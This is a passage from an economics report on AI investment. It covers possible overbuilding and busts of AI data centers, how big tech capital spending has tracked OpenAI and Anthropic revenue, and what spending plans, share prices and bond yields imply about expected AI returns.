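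Dark fiber is weaker evidence of a mistake than it looks. Digging the trench is most of the cost of a fiber line, so a careful company would lay far more fiber than it needed at first. The telecom figures also don't show whether the builders were extrapolating, like Greenwood and Hanson's ship owners, or testing a market of unknown size.

Barbarino and Jovanovic take the second view, concluding that telecom capacity grew too slowly in the 1990s and that the crash should have come earlier. When a company expands, everyone learns something about the size of the market, but the company pays the whole cost, so it expands too little. Their evidence is thin. They use telecom sales to measure capacity, which leaves out unused networks. Their simulated industry also grows more slowly than the real one did in the late 1990s, when extrapolation would have pushed companies to build more than a rational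 search for the market's size required.

Companies could also overbuild AI data centers by underestimating gains in efficiency, a risk suggested by the falling cost of bandwidth. If software efficiency triples every year, chips can do nine times as much work when a data center opens as they could when the company ordered them two years earlier. A company that forecast the amount of work correctly but planned for the old efficiency would build nine times the capacity it needed. AI companies know about this trend, and customers buy more work when it gets cheaper, so the actual error would probably be much smaller.

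### When a bubble leaves the chips behind

In Caballero (2026), *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, too much optimism can move the economy permanently to a better state, whereas overbuilding in the cases above meant waste. In his model, AI capital does work that people used to do, so more income goes to the people who own capital. Since the rich save a larger share of their income, interest rates fall, and the economy can support more capital.

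The economy can therefore settle in a state with little AI capital or one with a lot. If capital passes a threshold between the two, it keeps growing on its own, and otherwise it shrinks back. Investors with accurate beliefs never push capital past the threshold, because the returns don't justify the investment until enough capital is already there.

Optimistic investors can push the economy past the threshold. In Caballero's model, they start out believing that AI capital earns an extra return that it doesn't really earn. That belief raises share prices, which encourages investment. As evidence comes in, investors lower their estimate, quickly at first and then more slowly. If the belief halved in the first two years, for example, it would take two more years to fall to a third of its starting level. The economy needs less optimism as it approaches the threshold, so it crosses if capital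 gets there before investors' optimism falls too low.

If it does, share prices come down but the capital stays. If it doesn't, prices drop suddenly, investment falls, and the economy slowly returns to where it began. Either way, investors consume less during the boom and earn less than they expected. Workers' wages never end up lower than they started, and they rise in the successful case. In Caballero's earlier version, a loss of confidence could instead trigger the crash that investors feared.

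Caballero doesn't estimate how much AI capital would be enough, or whether the economy is near the threshold. He chose the numbers in his simulations to illustrate the mechanism. Most chips would fail within a few years, so the capital stays in place only because its owners earn enough to keep replacing it.

*Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) presents a less hopeful model of repeated booms, in which hype and reputation drive much of the demand for a new technology. Depending on conditions, the market either settles down or goes through irregular booms and busts that generally get larger. In the second case, the potential market keeps growing, which makes matters worse because demand recovers quickly after each bust and draws in another rush of investment. A large long-run market for AI would therefore not protect people who invest during a boom.

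### Why the takeoff models have no bust

The Full Takeoff Model can't produce overbuilding, because its wake-up is permanent. Davidson also assumes that buyers always want more chips than factories can make, so idle capacity can't build up. The model includes a delay between making chips and accumulating a large stock of them, but a delay causes a glut only when forecasts can be wrong.

In *GATE*, the default planner knows the future, so its spending can fall only if it planned the fall from the start. With the uncertainty add-on, a planner that had bet on full automation and then discovered a plateau would presumably cut spending sharply, like Zeira's investors when dividends stop growing, but no simulation reaches a plateau.

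Allowing a plateau would be a small change to *GATE* and would produce a bust without anyone being irrational. The bust would be milder than those in shipping or telecom. Compute arrives in GATE as soon as the planner pays for it, so no unfinished data centers would add to the glut after news of the plateau. The planner also has no debt, so it can't go bankrupt or lose its lenders' confidence, and it has no competitors to underestimate.

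### What a bust would do to takeoff

The two-equation model gives a rough idea of how long a bust would delay takeoff. As before, with a revenue elasticity of 0.5, effective compute grows at 2.8 a year and takeoff lasts 3.3 years. The table shows what happens if a bust interrupts this growth for two years and the old growth rate then returns.

| During the two-year bust | Effective compute after two years, compared with the start | Delay |
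|---|---|---|
| No bust | 270 times | None |
| Companies replace failed chips but add none; software improves as before | 9 times | 1.2 years |
| Companies buy no chips; software improves as before | 5 times | 1.4 years |
| Companies buy no chips; software improves half as fast | 1.6 times | 1.8 years |
| Companies buy no chips; software stops improving | 0.55 times | 2.2 years |

If companies stopped buying chips, a depreciation rate of 0.3 a year would shrink their stock by 45% in two years. Better software would more than make up for that, so effective compute would still grow, but only about 2.2-fold a year instead of 16-fold. A bust of this kind in the middle of takeoff would lengthen takeoff from 3.3 years to about 4.7.

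Software is the main reason to think progress would continue. Researchers would still have their ideas and all the chips already installed. But software research also needs money. Outside investors cover most of AI laboratories' spending, so a laboratory that lost its financing would probably have to lay off researchers and run fewer experiments. The last two rows of the table are therefore more realistic than the second and third if the bust hits the laboratories. If it mainly hits data center owners, laboratories with money left could do better than before because computing would be cheap.

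In a glut, competition between chip owners could push rents far down toward the cost of running the chips. An owner who has already paid for a chip does better renting it out for anything above its running cost than leaving it idle. A $30,000 chip that lasts five years loses about 70 cents of value an hour, while the electricity to run it costs about seven cents an hour, at ten cents a kilowatt-hour.

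Still, capacity at the peak of the glut in the worked example is only 1.86 times demand. Using all the idle capacity would raise effective compute by as much as it normally grows in under three months. A single developer could gain more by renting a much larger share of the world's chips for one training run. If that allowed a run ten times larger, the gain would equal about ten months of normal growth.

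Leftover chips also don't last as long as railways or optical fiber. Johnson and Novelli (2025), in *AI speculative boom*, distinguish booms that built something useful, such as nineteenth-century railways, from those that didn't, such as the Dutch tulip mania. AI data centers are in between. About a quarter of their cost goes into the building, which could house new chips for decades, but most of the rest goes into equipment that would be worn out or outdated by the time investors came back.

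Debt could turn a pause into a longer bust. Aldasoro and colleagues report that private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system, have lent AI companies more than $200 billion, for an average of 4.7 years. At a depreciation rate of 0.3, only about a quarter of the chips would still be working at the end of an average loan, so lenders could have little to sell if a borrower failed. The funds charge AI companies about the same interest rates as they charge other borrowers, even though share prices imply that AI will be extraordinarily profitable. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that either the lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating the profits.

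The wider economy would suffer too, leaving less money for any recovery in AI investment. Aldasoro and colleagues found that economic growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average after the earlier investment booms they examined. The largest slowdown followed the dot-com boom, although that boom was small relative to the economy. They also found little evidence that such booms raised growth over the next five years, even when new technology drove them.

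If a bust came before AI could do much work, it would delay takeoff but could make it faster once it began, as with late wake-up in Davidson's model. Software would keep improving while chip purchases stalled. When investors returned, they would have better software and far less hardware than they could afford, so they could scale up quickly.

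## How did AI capital spending respond to AI revenue from 2023 to 2025?

From 2024 to 2025, five large technology companies increased their capital expenditure (capex) by 69%, while OpenAI's annualized revenue more than tripled. The logarithmic increase in capex was 0.43 times the logarithmic increase in revenue. Other reasonable choices of what to count give ratios from 0.2 to more than 3. A model in which investors react to revenue needs one number for the strength of that reaction. None of these ratios is a good estimate of it, because spending also raised revenue and expectations raised both.

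### What the technology companies spent

Annual reports are the best source for spending. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) took yearly capital spending from the cash-flow statements of the five companies that build most of the AI infrastructure.

| Capex, $ billions | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 |
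| Alphabet (Google) | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 |

The five companies' combined capex fell in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year, even though the computing power of AI chips sold grew roughly sixfold. Amazon cut its capex by $11 billion, while the other four together raised theirs by $6 billion. The companies were buying far more AI hardware and less of other things, which the totals don't show.

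Much of the total is unrelated to AI. Amazon's figure includes spending on its shops and deliveries. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including $51.1 billion on its cloud computing business, AWS. AWS also serves many customers who don't use AI.

The series tracks cash flow, so it also initially leaves out most of the cost of finance leases, which are long-term rental contracts that accountants treat much like purchases. The company gets the chips or the building now and pays over several years. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* adds new finance leases to cash spending and gets nearly $500 billion for the same five companies in 2025, almost a third more than the table. Part of the difference is probably due to timing, because the table's figures for Microsoft and Oracle appear to cover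 fiscal years that end in June and May and so miss the second half of 2025.

The definition therefore affects the level of spending much more than its growth rate. Epoch AI finds that spending has grown 70% a year since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, close to the table's 69% for 2025.

The 2026 total of $755 billion also leaves out Elon Musk's xAI and the smaller cloud companies, which Wachter and Wachter estimate would raise it by about 12%, to $843 billion. Some data centers belong to partnerships. Meta owns 20% of projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, and it will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. Fitzgerald isn't sure whether even Meta's 20% will show up in its capex.

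### What AI companies earned

Revenue is harder to measure. OpenAI is a private company, and its best-known figures come from its finance chief, in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026). These figures, used earlier to estimate the revenue elasticity, are run rates and not revenue for each full year. TechSpot, a technology news site, reports from leaked accounts that OpenAI's revenue was $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025.

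The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) gives a third version, with revenue of $1 billion a quarter at the end of 2024 and about $2 billion a month at the end of 2025. Those rates equal $4 billion and about $24 billion a year. The $4 billion is hard to reconcile with Friar's $6 billion for 2024, and she doesn't explain how OpenAI calculated the $6 billion.

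Anthropic's numbers are more reliable because the company filed them with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge* reports them.

| Revenue, $ billions | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Friar's run rate | 2 | 6 | 20+ |
| OpenAI, latest quarter or month scaled up to a year | – | 4 | 24 |
| OpenAI, full year | – | 3.7 | 13.1 |
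| Anthropic, full year | 0.04 | 0.39 | 4.6 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, full year | – | 4.1 | 17.7 |

The last row adds OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues, which the companies count differently. According to a Russian article, *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), Anthropic includes all of its sales through cloud partners in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. If a customer paid $100 through a partner that kept $20, Anthropic would record $100 and OpenAI might record $80.

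OpenAI and Anthropic also earn only part of the industry's AI revenue. Google, Microsoft and Meta earn money from AI through cloud services, office software and better-targeted advertising, and they buy a large part of the chips. Leaving out China makes little difference, since Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the revenue of the six leading Chinese AI companies at about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined.

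The large internet companies mostly don't report their AI revenue separately. Microsoft first disclosed the revenue of Azure, its cloud business, in October 2026. It was $33.2 billion for the quarter, including everything Azure sells, according to the German stock analysis *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026). Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* estimates that generative AI added about $50 billion to these companies' revenue in the second quarter of 2025, beyond the growth their services already had. At that pace they would earn $200 billion a year from it, about fifteen times what OpenAI earned in 2025. The estimate depends on a guess about how fast search, social media and cloud services would have grown without AI.

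Adding cloud revenue to AI labs' revenue would count some money twice. OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025 included $10.59 billion that went to Microsoft, TechSpot reports. When a subscriber pays OpenAI and OpenAI uses the money to rent Microsoft's computers, the same dollars appear in both companies' sales. Some cloud revenue also comes from investors rather than AI customers. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's computing costs were twice its revenue, so investors had to cover at least half of those costs. A cloud company that built data centers in response to Anthropic's payments was partly responding to Anthropic's fundraising.

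### Response ratios

A simple way to compare the two series is to divide the logarithmic change in spending by the logarithmic change in revenue:

response ratio = ln(spending now / spending before) / ln(revenue now / revenue before)

From 2024 to 2025, the five companies' capex rose 1.69-fold and the revenue run rate Friar reported rose 3.33-fold. Dividing the logarithms of these increases, 0.52 and 1.20, gives an elasticity of 0.43, so each 10% rise in revenue went with a rise of a little over 4% in capex.

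| Spending | Revenue | Spending rose | Revenue rose | Response ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute in gigawatts, 2023–2025 | OpenAI, Friar's run rate | 9.5-fold | 10-fold | 0.98 |
| OpenAI's research and development, 2024–2025 | OpenAI, full year | 2.5-fold | 3.5-fold | 0.71 |
| Five companies' capex, 2024–2025 | OpenAI, Friar's run rate | 1.7-fold | 3.3-fold | 0.43 |
| Five companies' capex, 2024–2025 | OpenAI, full year | 1.7-fold | 3.5-fold | 0.41 |
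| Five companies' capex, 2024–2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic, full year | 1.7-fold | 4.3-fold | 0.36 |
| Five companies' capex, 2024–2025 | OpenAI, latest quarter or month scaled up | 1.7-fold | 6-fold | 0.29 |
| Five companies' capex, 2024–2025 | Anthropic, full year | 1.7-fold | 11.9-fold | 0.21 |
| Five companies' capex with leases, yearly growth since GPT-4 | Large internet companies' main digital services, yearly growth | 1.7-fold | 1.18-fold | 3.2 |

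The last row uses Synergy's figure for average revenue growth over the two years to mid-2025. That figure is so different because those services were already very large before generative AI. The pattern is similar over the longer period since 2021, with capex at the five companies growing more than twice as fast as their total revenue, according to *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*.

A ratio of one means that spending per dollar of revenue stayed the same, as the two-equation model assumes with its fixed reinvestment rate, and a ratio below one means it fell. The five companies spent about $55 for every dollar that OpenAI and Anthropic earned in 2024, and about $22 in 2025. If that drop reflects the industry as a whole, the earlier estimates of the revenue elasticity from industry growth were too low, because they assumed a constant reinvestment rate.

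The capex ratios are probably also too low because they include spending unrelated to AI. If $100 billion a year of the five companies' capex was non-AI spending in both years, their AI capex rose from $126 billion to $281 billion, and the ratio against Friar's run rate is 0.67 instead of 0.43. Subtracting $150 billion a year, the whole of their 2023 capex, more than doubles the ratio to 0.92, but that is too much to subtract because the companies were already buying AI chips in 2023.

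OpenAI's own ratio of 0.98 is less precise than it looks. OpenAI gives its 2023 compute as 0.2 gigawatts, which could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25 before rounding, and that alone puts the ratio between 0.88 and 1.10. The ratio also measures compute in gigawatts rather than dollars spent.

That ratio does not apply to the whole industry. Epoch AI points out that the leading laboratories still use less than half of the world's AI compute, so OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow their compute faster than the world total. Once the leading laboratories use most of it, their compute can grow only as fast as chip makers increase production.

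### 2026 as a check

More quarterly figures are available for 2026, partly because of Anthropic's filing. Some of the numbers below are approximate because they are calculated from reported growth rates. The capex row covers Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta and includes finance leases.

| $ billions | Q3 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex of four companies | 114 | 133 | 172 | 210 |
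| Anthropic's revenue | 1.4 | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| OpenAI's revenue | 3.4 | – | 6.7 | 10 |

Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, capex rose 84% and the two laboratories' combined revenue rose about 5.6-fold. The response ratio is 0.35, close to the 0.36 for 2024 to 2025, but I wouldn't read much into the match. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) counts five companies' purchases of property and equipment, which rose from $105.8 billion to $230.4 billion over about the same period. Using those figures, the ratio is 0.45.

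The ratio also varies within the year. From the first quarter to the second, capex rose 29% while Anthropic's revenue more than doubled, for a ratio of about 0.3. From the second to the third, capex rose 22% and Anthropic's revenue rose 47%, for a ratio of about 0.5. Capex growth slowed only a little while Anthropic's revenue growth slowed sharply, as one would expect if the companies had ordered most of the equipment long before.

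The cloud companies differ from one another at least as much. The table compares their growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026.

| Company | Capex growth | Cloud revenue growth | Response ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (AWS only) | 102% | 39% | 2.1 |
| Alphabet | 114% | 103% | 1.1 |
| Microsoft | about 30% | 48% | about 0.7 |

These companies sell similar services to overlapping customers, but their ratios differ threefold in one quarter. The Microsoft figure is the roughest because it is Fitzgerald's total minus the other three companies' figures.

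Anthropic comes closest to allowing a clean comparison, because its spending and revenue figures come from the same accounts. Its computing and infrastructure costs rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, while its revenue rose 14-fold. The ratio of log cost growth to log revenue growth was therefore 0.51. In the third quarter it was 0.63. Computing costs fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later, so a fixed reinvestment rate is a poor description of a company growing this quickly.

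### Why none of these is the number a model needs

Suppose that in the two-equation model, spending rises by θ% for every 1% rise in revenue, instead of in proportion to it. The steady growth rate of compute becomes

g = (h + θ·ε·a) / (1 − θ·ε)

With the values used before (h = 0.3, a = 1.1 and ε = 0.5), compute grows 5.5-fold a year if θ is 1 and about 2.0-fold if θ is 0.43. A θ of 2 or more makes the loop self-sustaining. A modeler's result therefore depends heavily on which response ratio from the table they use for θ.

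θ is the effect on spending of a rise in revenue that happens for some other reason, such as a new use for AI that customers discover by themselves. The ratios measure something else, because compute also brings in revenue. Friar writes that OpenAI's revenue "directly tracks available compute". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called compute "the literal key to increasing revenue", The Decoder reports. If they are right, much of OpenAI's ratio of 0.98 reflects compute raising revenue.

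The ratio could be close to 1 even if revenue had no effect on compute. If OpenAI had fixed its compute plans in 2023 and then ignored its revenue, θ would have been zero, but its compute would still have grown 9.5-fold. If software efficiency had also tripled each year and the revenue elasticity were 0.52, revenue would have grown tenfold as a result. The ratio would then be 0.98, and someone comparing the two series might conclude that OpenAI reinvests in step with its revenue.

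Expectations cause a similar problem. When people become more optimistic about AI, companies order more data centers and customers sign more contracts, so the two series rise together even if neither affects the other. Friar says that OpenAI has to commit to computing capacity years in advance, though she also says it commits money in stages "against real demand signals". The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic also has to book much of its capacity years ahead, before it knows how much its customers will use.

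Meta is the clearest case of a company investing before the revenue arrived. It spent $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 while telling investors that Muse, its AI model, would become profitable once its revenue had grown and the cost of running it had fallen more than tenfold.

Shifting the series in time doesn't separate cause from effect. If spending followed revenue, one might divide capex growth in 2025 by the growth of OpenAI's run rate a year earlier, which gives 0.48. If spending anticipated revenue, one might divide capex growth in 2024 by revenue growth a year later, which gives 0.34. Both ratios are plausible, and there is no way to choose between them.

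Until recently, the technology companies also didn't need AI revenue to pay for their data centers. In the first nine months of 2025, the operations of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta brought in $144 billion more than the companies spent on capex, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Most of that money came from advertising, shopping, software and ordinary cloud services. AI revenue could still influence their spending as evidence of what AI would earn later, but it didn't limit what they could spend. But PYMNTS finds that the five companies' latest quarterly capex was $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, and that only Microsoft covered its own. Capital spending could therefore respond to AI revenue quite differently in 2027 than it did in 2025.

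Shortages distort the data on both AI revenue and capital spending. Anthropic's filing describes "a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute", as quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). In 2025, the main bottlenecks in making AI chips were memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins a chip to its memory, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If a company wants to double its spending but can get only half of the extra chips, its spending will seem less responsive to revenue than it would be without the shortage.

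Shortages can also raise measured spending. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing capacity through short-term contracts, at much higher prices than it pays under multi-year agreements, so its spending rose by more than its compute did.

Finally, there are very few observations. Three yearly totals give only two changes, and the ratio of capex growth to OpenAI's run rate is 0.37 for the first and 0.43 for the second. These similar ratios do not show that the two series are connected, because any two series that grow every year will give a positive ratio. Quarterly data would provide about eleven changes, but neighboring quarters depend on the same contracts and construction projects, so they would be worth far fewer than eleven independent tests. Wachter and Wachter avoid the problem by asking how large a boom managers must expect, given what they are spending.

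### What would identify the effect

Revenue surprises are the most promising source of evidence. Analysts forecast a company's cloud revenue before it reports quarterly results. Those forecasts already reflect general optimism about AI, so the difference between reported and forecast revenue is mostly news. Researchers could then check how much the company changes its capex guidance (the amount it tells investors it plans to spend) for the following year, because by the time the news arrives it has ordered most of the current year's equipment.

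The October 2026 reports show the difficulty of measuring how spending plans would respond to results. Google's cloud revenue doubled and AWS had its fastest growth in nearly five years, yet Alphabet and Amazon left their 2026 guidance unchanged. They said only that spending would "increase significantly" or be "meaningfully more" in 2027, which is too vague to use in a regression. Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. A researcher who didn't read the explanation would record the cut as a negative response to good results.

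Fitzgerald's tally of the four companies' guidance for 2026 rose from at least $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $745 billion in July, while Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than doubled. The increase is consistent with a strong response to revenue, but it is one revision during a period when nearly everything about AI was growing. Data on five companies over 12 quarters would give researchers about 60 observations, and effectively fewer because the same news often reaches all five at once.

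Even a real revenue surprise might not come from demand. When customers want more computing than a company has, its revenue can beat the forecast because a data center opened early. Researchers would have to exclude those cases, perhaps by looking for surprises that came with higher prices and no unusual increase in capacity.

Order backlogs could help show whether companies invest on realized or expected returns. AWS had $578 billion of signed orders that it had yet to fulfill, more than twice as much as before. If capex followed the backlog and not current revenue, that would be evidence for expected returns, at least when a customer has signed for them. But some of the largest customers are the AI laboratories. Wachter and Wachter's estimate of Amazon's 2027 capex rests on contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic for seven gigawatts of computing. Those laboratories signed because of their own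 expectations, so the same question applies to their spending.

Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI would remove the effect of anything that influences both, such as chip shortages and general enthusiasm. Epoch AI finds that compute spending has been growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. In an earlier comparison, it found that Anthropic's revenue run rate had grown tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold since each passed $1 billion. In logarithms, the gap in spending growth is 0.27 times the gap in revenue growth, or 0.40 times using the sevenfold rate that Epoch AI gives for Anthropic's revenue since July 2025. These are the best figures here for judging how a laboratory's spending responds to its own success, but they cover only two companies, over periods that don't quite match. Anthropic's extra compute may also have brought in part of its extra revenue.

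Other events change how much money is available without changing what customers pay. After the October reports, the four largest companies lost almost $900 billion of market value, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. In a Bank of America survey the next month, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big cloud companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. If one did so while its AI revenue was still growing quickly, its spending would have responded to investors rather than customers. Anthropic planned to sell shares in November 2026, while OpenAI postponed its sale until 2027, which allows a similar comparison between the two laboratories.

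Microsoft's late deliveries would help measure the opposite effect, of compute on revenue. The delay reduced Microsoft's capacity for reasons unrelated to demand, so if Azure then grew less than analysts had expected before the delay, the shortfall would show how much revenue the missing compute would have earned.

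## What returns do investors' plans imply?

A researcher can also take companies' spending plans as given and work out how much AI would have to earn to justify them. Economists call this revealed preference, because they infer what people believe from what they pay for. The method doesn't require an estimate of how spending responds to revenue, but it assumes that companies invest to make a profit. It also shows only what managers expect, and they may be wrong.

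### Plans for 2026 and 2027

Wachter and Wachter forecast the capex of the five largest spenders in June 2026. Fitzgerald lists what four of them told investors at the end of October.

| $ billions | Wachter and Wachter's 2026 forecast | Companies' 2026 guidance, October | Wachter and Wachter's 2027 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 180 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 175 | 170 | 250 |
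| Meta | 135 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 65 | – | 105 |
| Total | 755 | 720–740 without Oracle | 1,090 |

No company had given a figure for 2027 in an official filing, so Wachter and Wachter estimated the last column from signed contracts, leases that hadn't started and revenue targets. Other forecasts are higher. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1.163 trillion. A German stock commentary, *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026), cites a forecast of about $1.3 trillion from Colette Kress of Nvidia, which sells the chips. Neither figure includes SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Wachter and Wachter guessed that xAI would spend $60 billion in 2027, but Finance.ua reports that SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion on data centers that year.

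Some of these plans would be hard for companies to cancel. At the end of September, Alphabet had promised to buy $924 billion of goods and services and had another $152 billion of leases and other obligations that hadn't started, according to UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026). Six months earlier, its purchase commitments were $332 billion, according to Wachter and Wachter, so they nearly tripled if both figures count the same things.

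### Inferring a boom from capex

Wachter and Wachter divide the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Each sector's output is

Y = z^(1−α)·K^α

K is the AI sector's capital, z is its productivity, and α, set at one-third, is the share of output that goes to the owners of capital. Each dollar of capital costs 40 cents a year, 15 cents for investors' return and 25 cents for depreciation. Occasionally a boom multiplies productivity by a factor B. The boom doesn't change the amount of capital, so each dollar of capital earns more than it costs, and companies buy more until the extra earnings are gone. In this model, that happens when capital has also grown by the factor B, whatever return investors require. The growth in capital therefore shows how large a boom managers think has happened.

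To measure that growth, Wachter and Wachter assume that in 2022 the five companies' $155 billion of capex only replaced what wore out. If a quarter of the capital wears out each year, the stock was $155 billion / 0.25 = $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027, actual and forecast capex adds up to $2,452 billion. They assume that companies replace a year's wear on the old stock, expand it to the new level all at once, and then replace the wear on the larger stock for three more years:

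2,452 = 155 + 620·(B − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × 620·B

This gives B = 2.69, so companies want about 2.7 times as much AI capital as before, or roughly $1,670 billion. At 40 cents per dollar of capital, it has to earn about $670 billion a year after staff, electricity and other running costs, up from about $250 billion before the boom.

The 2.7 applies only to AI capital. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics* (2026), Jessica Wachter says that if no more booms follow, the annual effect on the whole economy would be about as large as that of the 1990s IT boom. She also says that the companies' earnings need to rise by roughly as much as their productivity.

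### Growth after 2027

Wachter and Wachter allow for two more booms of the same size, one in 2029 and one in 2030, each with a 50% chance. They chose 50% because it represents the most uncertainty, so the probabilities in the table are not estimates.

| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | AI's share of output afterwards | GDP added by AI by 2030 | Yearly AI capex afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
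| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8% | 5% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19% | 20% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 39% | 58% | $3,192 billion |

In the moderate scenario, capex falls by 60% from its 2027 level even though managers were right about the first boom, because companies have finished catching up and only need to replace old equipment. Keeping capex at its 2027 level would take another boom.

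The paper's best-known figure, long-term growth of about 7% a year, comes from share prices, not capex. S&P 500 companies were paying dividends of about 1% of their share price. Wachter and Wachter assume that shareholders want a return of about 8% a year after inflation, so dividends have to grow by about 7% a year. A 4% chance each year of another 2.7-fold boom gives the AI sector that growth rate on average. The 8% includes an assumed 5% reward for the risk of holding shares, and lowering that to 4% would cut long-term growth by about a percentage point.

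The 7% is also the growth rate of the AI sector. The whole economy would grow that fast only once AI made up nearly all of it, and in the moderate scenario AI's expected share is only about 20% in 2050. Outcomes vary widely around the average. In 44% of the simulated futures, there are no more booms in the 20 years after 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI adds 30% to GDP by 2050 on average, but the middle 80% of outcomes range from 5% to 58%.

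### Bubbles, races and changed plans

Wachter and Wachter say in their slides that if managers are too optimistic, the implied boom is an upper bound on the true gain. They describe the alternative to a real boom as "the largest misallocation of capital in history". A listener on the Capitol Forum call suggested that the gain could also be less than 2.7 because companies might count on a government rescue. Investors who don't bear all their losses can accept lower expected returns. Wachter replied that the model doesn't include this.

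The spending might not happen either, but the result holds under fairly large changes. The same formula gives a B of about 2.4 if capex in 2027 only matches 2026, and 2.0 if it falls by half. Kress's $1.3 trillion would raise B to 2.9. The depreciation rate matters about as much. Wachter and Wachter get 2.2 with 15% a year, which allows for buildings that outlast the chips. A larger uncertainty is how much of the companies' ordinary capex was related to AI. If half of the $155 billion was for warehouses and other non-AI uses, and that spending continued unchanged, B would be about 4.4.

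The assumption about profit is harder to check, because a company may be spending to avoid falling behind its rivals. Wachter and Wachter cite Dasgupta and Stiglitz's 1980 result that companies in a winner-take-all research race together invest more than they would if they cooperated. To see how much this matters, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company as if it ignored its rivals. The implied boom is 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle.

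This shows that each company expects a lot from its own AI business, but some of the expected growth could come from taking the others' customers. In the earlier example, where five companies with 20% of the market each build for 30%, a 2.7-fold rise in each company's AI earnings would need only 1.8-fold growth in the market. Competition for market share could therefore explain a good part of the 2.7-fold rise without any company expecting the market to grow that much. Wachter and Wachter note that monopoly power would have the opposite effect, since a company protecting high prices would invest less than the boom justifies.

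### What interest rates show

If people expected AI to make them much richer, interest rates should already be high. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) explain in *AGI and the EMH* that people have little reason to save if they expect AI to make them rich or kill them, so lenders would want more interest in both cases. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors know.) But real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, were low on loans of 30 to 50 years. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly wrong.

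Wachter and Wachter put the real yield on 30-year US government bonds at 2.7% in May 2026. That is much easier to reconcile with investors who are unsure a boom will come than with investors as confident as the planner in *GATE*, who would require a return of about 34% when consumption grows 20% a year. Wachter and Wachter calculate that, for people with a risk aversion of 3, a possible boom would raise the risk-free interest rate by only about 0.2 percentage points in the moderate scenario and about half a point in the singularity scenario. People save in case the boom doesn't come, which holds rates down. With a risk aversion of 1, the rate could rise by almost two points.

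Uncertainty has a larger effect on the equity premium, the extra return that investors want for holding shares instead of safe bonds. Wachter and Wachter's headline increase of three percentage points applies only when AI has taken over the whole economy. The increase is 0.03 points in the moderate scenario and 0.6 points in the singularity scenario.

Bond yields have also moved the opposite way from what Chow and colleagues' argument would suggest. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied 30 release dates of major AI models from November 2022 to December 2025. Long-term US yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Tests against other dates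 found that many of these changes were too large to be chance.

A simple reading is that investors responded to good AI news by expecting slower growth in consumption, or a smaller chance of extreme outcomes such as extinction. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss explanations in which investors expected faster growth:

- AI could make the owners of shares richer while the households that buy bonds become poorer.
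- The gains could go to wealthy savers, as in Caballero's model, which would increase demand for safe bonds.
- Faster growth could make government debt easier to repay. Wachter and Wachter estimate that this might lower US yields by 0.2 to 0.4 points.

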